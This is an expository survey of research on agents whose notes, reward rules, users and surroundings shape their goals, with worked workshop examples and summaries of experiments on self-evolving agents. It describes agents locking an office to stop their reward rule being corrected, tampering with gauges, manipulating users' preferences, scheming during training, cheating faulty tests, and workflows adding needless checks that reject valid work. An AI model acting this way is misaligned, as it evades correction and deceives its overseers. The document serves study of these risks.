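The notes file in the workshop shows how much depends on the label. On Monday the agent thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that a supplier's steel swells by two hundredths of a millimetre after cutting. It can write a note telling itself to cut the pins that much under size. There is a 10 per cent chance that spilled coolant will ruin the note overnight, and without a note the agent cuts at full size. A good batch has a utility of 1 and a bad batch 0. If the agent writes the note, four histories are possible:

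| History | Probability | Pins | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note survives, steel swells | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | Good | 1 |
| Note survives, steel does not swell | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | Too small | 0 |
| Note is ruined, steel swells | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | Too large | 0 |
| Note is ruined, steel does not swell | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | Good | 1 |

Writing the note has an expected utility of 0.72 + 0.02, or 0.74. Leaving the file blank has an expected utility of 0.2, because full-size pins come out right only if the steel does not swell.

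If the file is part of the environment, the agent has one policy throughout: follow the note if there is one, and otherwise cut at full size. Writing the note is an ordinary action, and the 0.9 is the probability that the agent will see it on Tuesday. If the file is part of the agent, the agent's policy on Monday morning is to cut at full size. Writing the note replaces that policy, and the 0.9 is the probability that the new one will last until Tuesday. The puddle of coolant is equally likely under both descriptions, so the table and the expected utility are the same, but the policy changes only under the second description.

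*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) provides general mathematics for redrawing the line between agent and environment. It represents a situation as a grid whose rows are the agent's options and whose columns are the possible states of the environment, with an outcome in each cell. Suppose the agent chooses both the note and the cut. It has four options and the steel has two possible states, so the grid has eight cells. If the choice of note is moved into the environment, which the paper calls externalizing, the agent has two options and the environment has four states, but the grid contains the same eight outcomes. Internalizing moves a choice from the environment to the agent. The framework does not yet include probabilities, so it can show that the outcomes match but not how likely they are.

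The two descriptions give equal results only if the utility function scores what happens in the world. An agent that loses a point whenever it "modifies itself" would care whether a change is labeled self-modification. The formulas also have to be adjusted when switching between descriptions, since reading the note counts as a percept only if the file is outside the agent.

### What an agent must predict correctly

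An agent that correctly forecasts Tuesday's cutting will write the note whether it labels the file as agent or environment. The label can matter when the forecast is wrong. Everitt and colleagues' ignorant agent expects to keep its present policy even after replacing it. If it treats the file as environment, it correctly predicts that it will see the note and obey it, so it values writing at 0.74. If it treats the file as part of its policy, it expects to go on cutting at full size whatever it writes, so it values both options at 0.2 and has no reason to write the note. Its designer could fix this by relabeling the file as environment, but correcting the forecast would be safer.

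Some theorists have tried to build correct self-prediction into the agent from the start. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that predicts its own actions together with its percepts. Its hypotheses are about whole universes that contain the agent. If the true universe is among them, its predictions converge on the truth, even when the future does not resemble the past. Such an agent could learn that notes of a certain kind lead to cuts of a certain kind without deciding whether the notes are part of itself or part of its environment.

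Having the true universe among the hypotheses is a demanding condition. Wyeth and Hutter study a simpler agent that feeds its actions and percepts into one general-purpose predictor as a single stream. In a world that only repeats the agent's last action back to it, there are sequences of actions for which the predictor never reliably learns this simple rule. An adversary would have to choose those sequences, and nobody knows whether the agent would ever produce one itself. A standard adjustment to the predictor's probabilities removes the problem in worlds without chance.

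Perfect self-knowledge creates another difficulty. *Embedded Agency* points out that if an agent is certain it won't take an action, it gives that action probability zero. The usual formula for the action's expected utility then involves dividing zero by zero. To compare its options on Monday, the workshop agent has to predict Tuesday's cut for each one, so it should not be certain in advance which it will take.

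### When an agent has to rely on the note

So far we have assumed that the agent forecasts the effects of its own edit. It may also have to act on a note that has become false without its knowledge. Suppose the steel swells, but a computer fault changes the note to read that the steel does not swell. The agent's notes have been right 19 times out of 20.

An agent with a full memory also remembers three trial cuts, each with a result ten times as likely if the steel swells as if it doesn't. If the agent began with even odds, the trials raise the odds of swelling to 1,000 to 1. It treats the note as one more piece of evidence, which counts against swelling by 19 to 1. That leaves odds of about 53 to 1 in favour of swelling, so the agent is 98 per cent sure that the steel swells and does not act on the note.

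A limited agent ran the same trials but kept no memory of them, because it had written down the result. From the note alone, it is 95 per cent sure that the steel does not swell, so it cuts at full size and spoils the whole batch. Both agents want good pins, trust the file equally and reason in the same way. The limited agent goes wrong because it has nothing to check the note against.

Greater intelligence would not necessarily help. In their paper on memory, Orseau and Ring study agents with unlimited computing power whose records the environment can alter. Such an agent can sometimes prove that its record is false because it contains an action the agent would never have taken. But the environment can avoid detection by letting the agent act normally for a while, erasing the latter half of the new record, changing the last remaining observation, and repeating the process. Every action in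 the record is then one the agent would have taken, and the number of alterations can keep growing as long as the agent runs.

Orseau and Ring also describe an environment that keeps resetting the agent's memory to the same state and rewards the agent only for doing something different from before. An agent that always responds to the same memory in the same way is never rewarded, while one that picks at random between two actions is rewarded about half the time. They conclude that an agent whose memory can be altered should treat it as uncertain evidence about the past, including its own actions and even the time.

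The false note is dangerous because the limited agent relies on it. If the owner copied the file into the agent's internal storage, the same false line would spoil the same pins. An internal record that no routine reads could be completely wrong and do no harm. The full-memory agent can leave its notes on the bench and lose little. Location matters indirectly, because it affects who can alter a record and how easily the agent can inspect it. But altering a record can redirect the agent only if the record influences what the agent does.

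The first three conditions that Clark and Chalmers set out are a fair measure of how much an agent relies on an external record, even if Adams and Aizawa are right that a notebook is never part of a mind. An agent that always consults a record, can always reach it and never questions it will act on whatever is written there. Questioning the record would do the most to reduce this reliance, if the agent has something else to check it against.

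People often give up that second source once they trust the first. *Let it go*, a paper on how people use reminders, describes experiments in which participants wrote down lists of words. Those who expected to have the lists during the test, but then had to do without them, remembered fewer words than those who had expected no help. *Consequences of cognitive offloading* reports a similar trade-off in a pattern-copying task. Participants who looked back at the original more often worked faster but generally remembered less of it afterwards. These experiments measured memory, not goals, and artificial agents may not behave like people. They do suggest that a reliable notebook can become a risk, because people who have come to trust it may remember less of what they would need to check it.

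An agent cannot avoid all reliance by growing larger. Lewandowski and colleagues point out that a world containing an agent always has more capacity than the agent, however large the agent's memory. The agent with a full memory is therefore an idealisation, and a real agent has to choose which records to keep, which to check, and which to take on trust.

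## Goals that depend on things outside the agent, 2011–2026

An agent that relies on a false note about steel makes bad pins, but it still wants good ones. Other things outside an agent can help determine what it is trying to achieve. The program that scores its work may run on a computer it can access. It may learn its goals from people whose opinions it influences. Its goal may refer to objects it could change so much that the goal no longer clearly applies to them.

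### A reward rule within the agent's reach

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number that a rule, usually a program on a nearby computer, calculates from information about the state of the world. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) ask when an agent has reason to tamper with the rule or the information it uses.

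In their main example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a small grid. Its designers want diamonds in the goal area, but the reward rule mistakenly favours rocks. One square stands for the user, who corrects the rule when the agent passes. Two other squares are switches that let the agent set the rule itself. An agent that maximizes the reward it receives will set the rule to reward both rocks and diamonds, then push both into the goal area.

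One remedy is to have the agent score every possible future by the current rule, as the realistic and ignorant agents in the 2016 proofs do. Let Sₜ be the state of the world at step t, and θₜ the version of the rule at that step. The ordinary agent maximizes the sum of R(Sₜ; θₜ) over all later steps. At step k, the modified agent maximizes the sum of R(Sₜ; θₖ), so a later rule that gives higher scores adds nothing to the value of its current plans.

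On the grid, an agent that foresees that it will act on a later rule, like the realistic agent, avoids the user so that the user can't correct the rule, and keeps gathering rocks. An agent that expects to keep following the present rule, like the ignorant one, has no reason to avoid the user or touch the switches, so the user corrects the rule and the agent gathers diamonds.

Suppose the workshop agent's reward rule is stored on a computer in the owner's office and gives one point for each good pin. The agent makes 100 good pins a day and has ten days left. Tomorrow the owner will change the rule to reward bolts instead. The agent could prevent this by locking the office, but then it would make only 80 pins today.

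If the agent plans for the change, it values locking the office at 80 + 9 × 100, or 980 points. It values leaving the office open at only 100, because it expects to make bolts from tomorrow. It therefore locks the office. If the agent ignores the change, it expects to make pins for all ten days either way. It values locking the office at 980 points and leaving it open at 1,000, so it leaves the office open.

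An agent that plans ahead has the same reason to guard a program in the user's office as one inside its own casing, because either would determine what it does later. Its designers may not want it to guard either one. Everitt and colleagues think the better design depends on whether protecting the program from accidents or letting the user change it matters more.

They also describe an agent that treats the user's instructions as evidence of what the user wants, not as the goal itself. This agent gains nothing by falsifying the evidence, but it may want more of it and could question the user forcefully to get it. It also depends on its designers' assumptions about how instructions relate to wishes. If those assumptions are wrong, it may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative.

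### The workshop gauge

An agent that scores the future by today's rule can still gain by tampering with the gauge. Suppose the rule gives a point for each pin that the gauge shows as within 0.01 millimetres of 20.00. If the agent resets the gauge so that a 20.10-millimetre pin reads 20.00, it can collect points for bad pins without changing the rule. Everitt and colleagues gave the agent a similar option in a version of the grid, where it could stick pictures of diamonds to its own camera lens.

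The agent has less reason to falsify the gauge if it also uses the gauge to guide its cutting, because a false reading would then deprive it of information it needs. A separate gauge used only for the rule removes this deterrent.

The AI researcher Bill Hibbard proposed a more reliable remedy, which is to reward the agent according to what it believes about the pins. An agent that has turned the screw knows that a reading of 20.00 now means 20.10. It believes the pins are too wide, so it gets no points for them. It also has a reason to keep the gauge accurate, since it needs to know how wide its pins are.

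This works only if the agent's observations sometimes reveal the truth about the pins and the rule interprets its beliefs correctly. One version of the agent might record 90 per cent confidence that a pin is good as (0.9, 0.1), and a later version might record the same confidence as (0.1, 0.9). A rule written for the first version would reward the later one for bad pins. An agent that plans for such changes has a reason to protect its way of representing the world as well as its reward rule.

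### When the goal comes from people

A recommendation system that predicts what readers will click can succeed by making better predictions or by changing its readers so that they become easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, study systems that change their own incoming data like this. They point out that a system may have an incentive to do so and still not act on it, because its training hides the benefit.

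The researchers tested this with a game in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating at the current step but lowers the next step's reward by a full point. They trained agents to maximise only the current step's reward, and the plain learning algorithms almost always learned to defect. They then added an outer loop that repeatedly replaced the worst fifth of a population of learners with copies of the best fifth. With this loop, learners in large populations often cooperated. The rewards had not changed, but the outer loop favoured learners that had improved their own later circumstances.

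In a simulated news service, the same outer loop made predictions accurate sooner but also changed users' interests faster and further. Krueger and colleagues built the simulation so that showing a topic to users always increased their interest in it. The result shows that a change in training can lead a system to exploit such an effect, but it does not measure how strong the effect is in real readers. The researchers also tried moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from changes it had made. This largely worked in the game but not in the news simulation.

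The news system's goal of accurate prediction stays the same. But if a system's goal is to give people what they want, changing the people changes what the goal requires. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he became a conspiracy theorist. The system loses 100 points for showing him the first one and gains 100 for each later one. A system that adds up Bob's satisfaction at each moment will convert him if it has more than two steps.

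A system that served the preferences Bob had at the start would avoid this, but if he was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it would keep him one and try to win him back if he changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues adapt another example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his original ambition would push him into that life and keep him there.

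Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment, each with a different answer to the question of which preferences should count.

| Notion of alignment | Preferences that count | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at each moment | Rewards the system for making the person easier to please |
| Final reward | Those the person has at the end | Lets the system change the person in any way that ends in approval |
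| Initial reward | Those the person has at the start | Tends to lock them in, and can leave the person unhappy, like the poet |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping the person to develop better ones, and can still cause unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those at each moment, but the system may not alter how they develop | May leave the system almost nothing to do |
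| Myopic reward | Those at the present moment, looking one step ahead | Makes the system less capable, and still allows quick influence such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One set that somebody has chosen as correct | Requires a contestable choice, and can still push the person away from that set |
| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to have, none of which may rate the system worse than inaction | May allow only inaction |

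The examples are tiny, and they show that each notion can fail but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic because people generally help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count when preferences change.

The workshop agent would face the same choice if its goal were to make pins that the owner approves. It might show the owner slightly wider pins each month until the owner accepted 20.05 millimetres, which would count as success by the real-time standard. An agent using the initial standard would keep making 20.00-millimetre pins even if the owner later had a good reason to want wider ones.

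An agent can protect its code by preventing changes to it, but it should not protect its owner's opinions that way. Krueger and colleagues note that giving a system no incentive to change people's preferences is different from giving it an incentive to preserve them. Giving it no incentive to change them is often better, because people should remain free to change their minds after hearing a good argument. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that assistants fitted to people's past preferences could slow changes in the values of whole societies. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not inherently bad, so designers should aim to govern it rather than eliminate it.

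### Feedback between AI systems and the people who correct them

Developers often retrain AI systems on people's reactions, so the people and the systems change each other. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models this with one AI adviser and N − 1 users who all try to estimate the same quantity. The adviser learns from the users' opinions, and each user learns from the adviser as if it were an independent source, although its advice partly reflects what that user told it earlier. The users therefore count their own opinions twice, and the adviser then learns from the result.

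Let λ₁ be the weight that the adviser gives each user's opinion, and λ₂ the weight that each user gives the adviser's. Everyone's estimate eventually settles on the truth if (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is at most 1, and on something false if it is greater than 1. With 100 users, the estimates settle on something false if both weights exceed 0.1.

The model leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI learns independently of its users, which Qiu and colleagues acknowledge would work against lock-in. They also studied real conversations with OpenAI's GPT models and found sudden, lasting drops in the diversity of ideas in users' messages after new versions came out. They found increases too, so the data only partly fit the hypothesis.

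*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that retrains on whichever of its outputs users pick, while the users' tastes drift towards what it shows them. If the model trains only on those picks, an item with a large enough early lead can take over completely, and users come to favour its features. Mixing in enough data from a fixed outside collection makes the system settle into the same stable state wherever it starts. The collection also guarantees each kind of item a minimum share of the output. For example, if the collection supplies 30 per cent of the training data and a tenth of the collection is landscapes, landscapes will always make up at least 3 per cent of the model's output.

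People who correct an AI system may also become worse at correcting it. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, imagine a hospital where radiologists confirm an AI's suggestions and the AI learns from their confirmations. The radiologists get less practice working alone, so they catch fewer of the AI's errors. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) makes a similar argument about tired supervisors who approve any fluent explanation, so that training on their approval rewards fluency more than good work.

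*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model may treat any challenge from a person as a sign that its answer was wrong, and give in even when the person is mistaken. People may also reward this deference. In experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants trusted models more when the models affirmed their views.

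But there is good evidence that flattery does not always make people's decisions worse. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment in which a measurably sycophantic model made participants' choices more alike on average, and more accurate where there was a right answer. It also reports little evidence that users' preferences between models make sycophancy more harmful. The experiment provides less evidence about feedback loops, whose effects may appear only after many rounds of retraining.

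### Goals about things that change beyond recognition

An agent's goal usually refers to things in its model of the world, such as pins or temperatures. If a better model replaces the old one, those things may not appear in it. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), de Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. An agent's ontology is the set of things and states its model contains. For example, an agent that knows only classical physics might aim to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If its new quantum model did not include atoms, the agent could not evaluate its plans until it had translated its goal into the new model's terms.

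De Blanc proposes finding the map φ from states of the new model to states of the old one that makes the two models' predictions about what the agent's actions do and what it will observe match as closely as possible. The agent then scores each new state s as U(φ(s)), where U is the original utility function, averaging over the old states if s matches more than one.

De Blanc tried his method on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four positions, then discovers that it has five. The method matched the ends of the new corridor to the ends of the old one, so the agent still wanted to stand at the right-hand end. It split the new middle position about evenly between the two old middle ones. If the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four positions, the same map would have given the new fourth position a score of 1 and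 the middle one about a half. That is a reasonable translation, but others would be too. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and impractical for large models.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposes defining an agent's goal in terms of a model that the agent has yet to learn. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that the agent should update its utility function as its model improves but, like the realistic agent, might remove the updates to protect its current function.

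In de Blanc's examples, the agent's model changes but the world does not. An agent could cause a similar problem by changing the world. Suppose the workshop agent also has the goal of keeping the owner's old lathe running. Over several years it replaces the motor, the spindle and the bed, and finally builds what is left into a machine that prints metal parts. The agent's code hasn't changed, but it doesn't specify whether this machine counts as the old lathe. If the agent foresees this problem, it can use its present goal to decide whether to go ahead. It would have no such choice if it discovered that its physics was wrong, because the world was never as its old model described.

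### Whether goals are separate from habits and skills

Guarding a reward rule or a utility function protects an agent's goal only if the goal is stored there. Carlsmith discusses this in *Scheming AIs*, a 2023 report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training to gain power later. Training might improve such a system's skills without affecting its goal if the goal is kept in a separate "goal slot". If the goal is instead mixed up with the system's habits, tastes and skills, training that changes one will probably change the others.

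Carlsmith imagines a soft-hearted animal rights activist who works at a factory farm for decades, intending to donate the earnings to animal charities. Throughout that time, a machine adjusts the activist's brain to make them better at the job. Carlsmith suspects that the activist would become less sensitive to the animals nearby, and might even learn to enjoy parts of the work. The activist might still care enough about animals to donate the money, so the plan's success depends on how much their values change.

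The machine in the example stands for AI training, but an agent that keeps learning from its work could change in a similar way without any machine. If its goal is mixed with its skills, its choice of where to work partly determines what it will later want. An agent whose goal is entirely separate from its skills could take the same job and learn only how to do it.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, note that humans seem to store their values as a mixture of heuristics, intuitions and patterns of thought. They leave open whether advanced AI systems will do the same. *Alignment as a Dynamic Process* argues that such systems may well have aims that change fundamentally during their lifetimes, in which case designers would need to guide how those aims develop.

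A separate store might not be enough either. Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with pointing out that many hidden goals could lead a system to behave equally well in training. If a system behaves well only so that it can make paperclips later, training would not favour keeping that goal, and could change it to making staples without affecting the system's behaviour.

### Surroundings that protect a goal

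An agent can also change its surroundings to keep its goal stable, much as earthworms alter the soil to suit the kidneys they inherited from their ancestors. Finnveden and colleagues describe how institutions run by advanced AI could do this for very long periods.

The simplest protection is to keep several copies. Suppose each copy of a yes-or-no entry in the workshop's specification has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong. If the agent keeps three copies and follows the majority, it will be wrong about three times in 10,000. With five copies, it will be wrong about once in 100,000. Other error-correcting codes can achieve similar reliability with less storage.

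These figures apply only if the errors are independent. If a faulty scanner made every copy, the majority could be wrong as often as a single copy. A fire could also destroy every copy in one building, so Finnveden and colleagues recommend keeping copies in many distant places.

Error correction preserves the text of a goal, but an agent's interpretation of that text can still drift as the agent learns. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could keep the original version of an AI system and start fresh copies of it for difficult decisions. It could explain the situation differently to each copy and compare their answers. It could also frequently reset the systems that do the daily work, and have less experienced copies check the decisions of those that have learned more. In the workshop, an agent that had spent a year ruling on borderline pins could refer a hard case to a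 copy of itself from the first day.

The copy would still have to learn enough about the past year to judge the case, and what it learned might change its judgement. It can be unclear whether such a change is drift or a sensible response to new facts. An institution that feared any drift could forbid the inquiries that might cause it, even if this halted progress in philosophy or technology. Finnveden and colleagues include this as an extreme possibility and hope few institutions would choose it. They also warn that frequent resets could be seriously wrong if AI systems have morally important interests.

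"AGI and Lock-In" concludes that, with advanced AI, an institution without serious rivals could probably pursue a chosen goal for millions of years. The paper argues that this is feasible without predicting that anyone will do it. The methods would preserve bad goals as effectively as good ones.

An agent that resisted every change in its surroundings affecting its goals would never set up these protections. But once it relies on them, it has reason to guard them, because anyone who altered two of the workshop's three copies of the specification could change what the agent aims to make without touching its code.

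## Experiments on agents changed by their memory, tools and surroundings, 2025–2026

Since 2025, researchers have tested how AI agents behave after their notes, tools or surroundings change. Most of these experiments measure behavior, such as how often an agent refuses a harmful request. They give less direct evidence about an agent's final goals, which can stay the same even when it starts behaving badly.

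### A path that does the work of memory

The simplest of these agents are the ones that Martin and colleagues trained to find a goal on a grid, with or without a visible path. They prove that an artifact, an observation that guarantees an earlier one, lets an agent keep a shorter record. If a history H contains m observations, including at least one artifact, then there is a history H′ with m − 1 observations for which

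I(Oₜ₊₁; H) = I(Oₜ₊₁; H′)

Here Oₜ₊₁ is the next observation, and I measures how much a history reveals about it. H′ is as informative as H because the artifact already implies the observation that H′ leaves out. Two artifacts that imply the same observation together save only one entry. The theorem also requires complete certainty, so it would not cover a notes file that other people can edit.

On the grid, an agent saw only a small patch of its surroundings. It earned one point for reaching the goal and nothing for any other move. Martin and colleagues trained each kind of agent 30 times. The smallest agents, with 16 weights per action, reached the goal reliably when they could see the shortest path. Without a path, agents of this type needed at least 256 weights.

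The researchers had drawn that path themselves, so it could guide an agent that had never walked it, more like a signpost than a memory. But the agents did more than follow lines. An agent with 256 weights and a random path in view did better than one with 400 weights and no path, perhaps because the marks helped it tell places apart. In another test, the agent left its own trail, which gradually faded. With a trail, an agent with 256 weights did at least as well as a larger agent without one. At 400 weights, the trail's advantage was too uncertain to support a conclusion.

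The reward was the same in every version, so the path changed how well the agents pursued their goal but not the goal itself. Martin and colleagues did not move a good path after training an agent on it, which would have tested how far relying on the path could mislead the agent.

### Agents that retrain their own model

Most of the other experiments use agents that run on large language models, which are programs trained to continue text. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested four ways such an agent can become less safe as it learns: retraining its model, collecting memories, acquiring tools, and rearranging its workflow (the steps in which it calls the model and combines the answers).

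The researchers studied retraining in models that invent coding tasks, solve them and train on the results. They tested each model on standard sets of harmful requests before and after this process. Every retrained model gave safe answers less often, even though the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Safety declined gradually in the two models they tested every ten steps over 200 steps. A round of safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe answers from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent, still below its original level.

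Shao and colleagues also tested an agent that had taught itself to operate a computer. Before its training, it refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites, which imitate real sites to steal information. After training, it followed the instructions and clicked on the sites.

Retraining is a change to the self by the usual definitions, but it is unclear whether it changed these models' goals. A model might refuse harmful requests because it aims to avoid harm, or only because earlier training gave it the habit. The results suggest that these models do not store their caution separately from their skills, since training on coding eroded it. Carlsmith's example of the activist at the factory farm would lead one to expect this.

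### Memories that an agent writes for itself

In the memory experiment, a coding agent used the same model throughout, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-480B. It worked through 50 programming problems in three rounds and summarised what it had learned as strategies and memories. Shao and colleagues then gave it 160 requests for malicious code, such as viruses and spyware. The agent refused 99.4 per cent of them without the memory and 54.4 per cent with it. The share of successful attacks rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. The remaining quarter of the agent's responses with the memory were neither refusals nor successful attacks.

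The agent wrote these memories itself while doing ordinary software work, so nobody was trying to make it less careful. But the two tests also used different prompts. Both described the agent as a helpful coding assistant, but only the one with the memory encouraged it to learn from earlier successes and use the same strategies. A long prompt about finished coding tasks might also make a model more willing to write any code at all. Giving the agent irrelevant memories under the same prompt would show how much of the fall came from what it had learned.

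When the researchers then added an instruction to treat the memories as reference only and to decide independently, the agent refused 66.9 per cent of the requests. Part of the change therefore came from how much authority the agent gave its memories. A new final goal of writing malware would not explain that part well, because a reminder to decide independently would give an agent with that goal no reason to refuse.

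Changes to memory are also easier to undo than retraining. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, point out that people can reverse a change to an agent's text but cannot precisely roll back a change to a model's weights. Deleting the coding agent's memory would recreate the conditions of the first test, in which it refused almost everything. The retrained models had no such file to delete, although someone who had kept a copy of the old weights could go back to using them.

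### Memories that researchers wrote

In another set of tests, Shao and colleagues wrote the memories themselves for 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the agent three past successes, three past failures and a new request. In more than 60 per cent of the cases, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did what had worked before at the expense of the customer or the business. In one medical case, the agent told a person who had been shot to breathe deeply. Without the memories, no model gave an unsafe answer.

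These tests show how a model responds to a misleading record, but not how it comes to write one. Lin and colleagues would not call this self-evolution, because they reserve that term for agents that decide when and what to change. The prompt in the customer-service cases also defined a successful interaction as one the customer rated 90 or higher. An agent that offered unrequested refunds was therefore pursuing the goal in its prompt, using a bad method it had learned from its memories.

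The researchers also let a customer-service agent build up its own memory over 100 rounds with simulated customers, and tested it with ten requests every ten rounds. The safety of its answers barely changed until round 60, when it dropped sharply. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it then began to treat refunds as the way to get high ratings.

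Shao and colleagues contrast this sudden change with the gradual decline during retraining. The contrast makes sense, because one vivid memory entry can affect every later request, while each training step usually changes the weights only slightly. But the two experiments used different models and measured different faults. With only ten test requests, a few changed answers also look like a collapse. Both experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, which newer ones have since replaced.

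### Tools and workflows

The tool experiments used pairs of similar tasks. In a typical pair, the agent first unpacked an ordinary archive file and could save the tool it made to do so. It then had to unpack an archive that might contain a file designed to overwrite part of the system. Across 25 such pairs and eight models, agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5 per cent of the time. The tool was flawed in slightly more than half of these failures, and in the rest the agent used a sound tool carelessly.

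One agent built a tool that removed a fixed list of personal details, such as names and phone numbers, from customer records. It later used the tool on medical records and left in age and postcode, which can also identify a patient. The agent still had the goal of protecting people's privacy, but its stored list of what to remove was inadequate for that goal.

Agents were worse at judging other people's tools. Shao and colleagues created 371 samples by hiding malicious code in copies of popular software projects, and the best of six models refused only 7.28 per cent of them. This provides little evidence about change over time, because an agent with no history of learning could also fail to notice the danger.

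The workflow experiment began with an agent that answered each coding request in one step. An automatic search then looked for a workflow that scored better on ordinary programming problems. The winning workflow made three attempts at each problem and chose the best. The model stayed the same, but the share of malicious requests that the agent refused fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent.

This could happen without any change in the model. Suppose the model refuses in 36.3 per cent of attempts, the three attempts are independent, and the last step picks an answer with code whenever there is one. The agent then refuses only when all three attempts are refusals, which happens 4.8 per cent of the time (0.363³). Real attempts at the same request are not independent, so the close match with 5.6 per cent may be partly luck. But Shao and colleagues did find that the last step tended to choose the more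 detailed answer even when it was more harmful, so a selection rule that looked harmless made the agent more dangerous.

### The follow-up in February 2026

In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the memory tests on 11 newer models, again using 40 designed cases, ten for each kind of work. The table gives the average share of unsafe answers across the models.

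| Kind of work | No memory | With memory | With memory and a warning about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 48% | 81% | 54% |
| Customer service | 1% | 89% | 80% |
| Medicine | 0% | 64% | 55% |
| Finance | 1% | 32% | 24% |

The averages hide large differences in how much the same record misled each model. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe answers in any column. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 went from no unsafe answers to 100 per cent in customer service, where the warning did not help, but it gave none in finance.

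Resistance to bad memories did not carry over to tools. In the paired tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reused a stored tool unsafely 40 per cent of the time, and the other models ranged from 24 to 56 per cent. Liu and colleagues report a rate of zero before the agents could make tools, but the agents then had no stored tools to reuse. Failure rates for malicious software from the internet ranged from 82 to 95 per cent. A safety reminder reduced the rate from 86 to 3 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but one of the smaller models stayed at 89 per cent.

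Liu and colleagues also studied agents that could rewrite their own core instructions. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program for personal AI agents, which keeps these instructions in an editable text file called SOUL. They spent 48 hours on Moltbook, a discussion site for such agents. Some rewrote much of the file after reading other agents' posts, but those whose original instructions prioritized security mostly left it unchanged.

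The researchers gave one rewritten file to four models, then tested each on 30 web pages containing hidden instructions meant to hijack the agent. Successful attacks fell from 1 to 0, 11 to 10, 7 to 4 and 16 to 10 in the four models, probably because many posts on Moltbook discussed security and the agents had picked up some caution. The result could have been different on a site full of bad advice.

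Rewriting SOUL is the edit in these studies that comes closest to an agent changing its own goals. The agents that left the file unchanged behaved somewhat as the theory of goal preservation predicts. But their instructions also told them to verify what others said, so they may have been following a rule about outside advice rather than protecting a goal. Liu and colleagues measured the agents' edits by counting changed lines, which does not show whether a change affected an agent's goals.

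### Keeping old abilities

An agent can also lose skills as it learns. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, May 2026) tested whether agents that adapt to new tasks get worse at old ones. In the memory experiment, the model stayed fixed while the agents built up notes on three areas of mathematics, then kept updating them while studying geometry. Their accuracy in the three earlier areas fell from 83.9 to 81.6 per cent. When the researchers protected notes that had repeatedly proved useful, accuracy fell only to 83.3 per cent.

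The same idea underlies all their remedies. At each stage, the agent looks for the state R that minimises

Lₜ(R) + λΩₜ(R, Rₜ₋₁)

Lₜ, the agent's loss, measures how badly it does on the new tasks. Ωₜ measures how far R departs from whatever supported the old tasks, and λ sets how much that departure counts. R can stand for the model's weights, its notes, its stored skills or its workflow, though each needs its own version of Ωₜ. Yu and colleagues penalise changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. For workflows, they give the system rewriting them a reminder of what the original workflow was for.

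Their mathematical analysis explains why the size of an edit is a poor guide to its danger. For small updates, the damage to old tasks depends on whether the update moves the agent in a direction those tasks are sensitive to, so a smaller edit can do more damage than a larger one.

In the workflow experiment, the agent learned harder customer-service tasks by revising its workflow after each failure. It kept adding checks that made sense individually but together led it to reject valid actions and give up on tasks it could have finished. With GPT-5.1, the agent afterwards completed 41.8 per cent of simple tasks, compared with 52.8 per cent when the researchers applied their remedy.

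These results are not evidence that the goal changed, since a correct answer counted as correct at every stage. But under the wide definition of goal stability, an agent that keeps its goal but loses the ability to serve it has still failed, and the experiment shows that precautions can cause this failure.

### Learning to cheat from other agents

An agent's surroundings include other agents and the work they leave in shared files. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments, with designs and predictions fixed in advance, on whether agents pick up cheating from such files. The experiments cover 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked. No model's weights changed during the experiments.

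Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade writing code to satisfy particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Making the faulty test pass counted as cheating.

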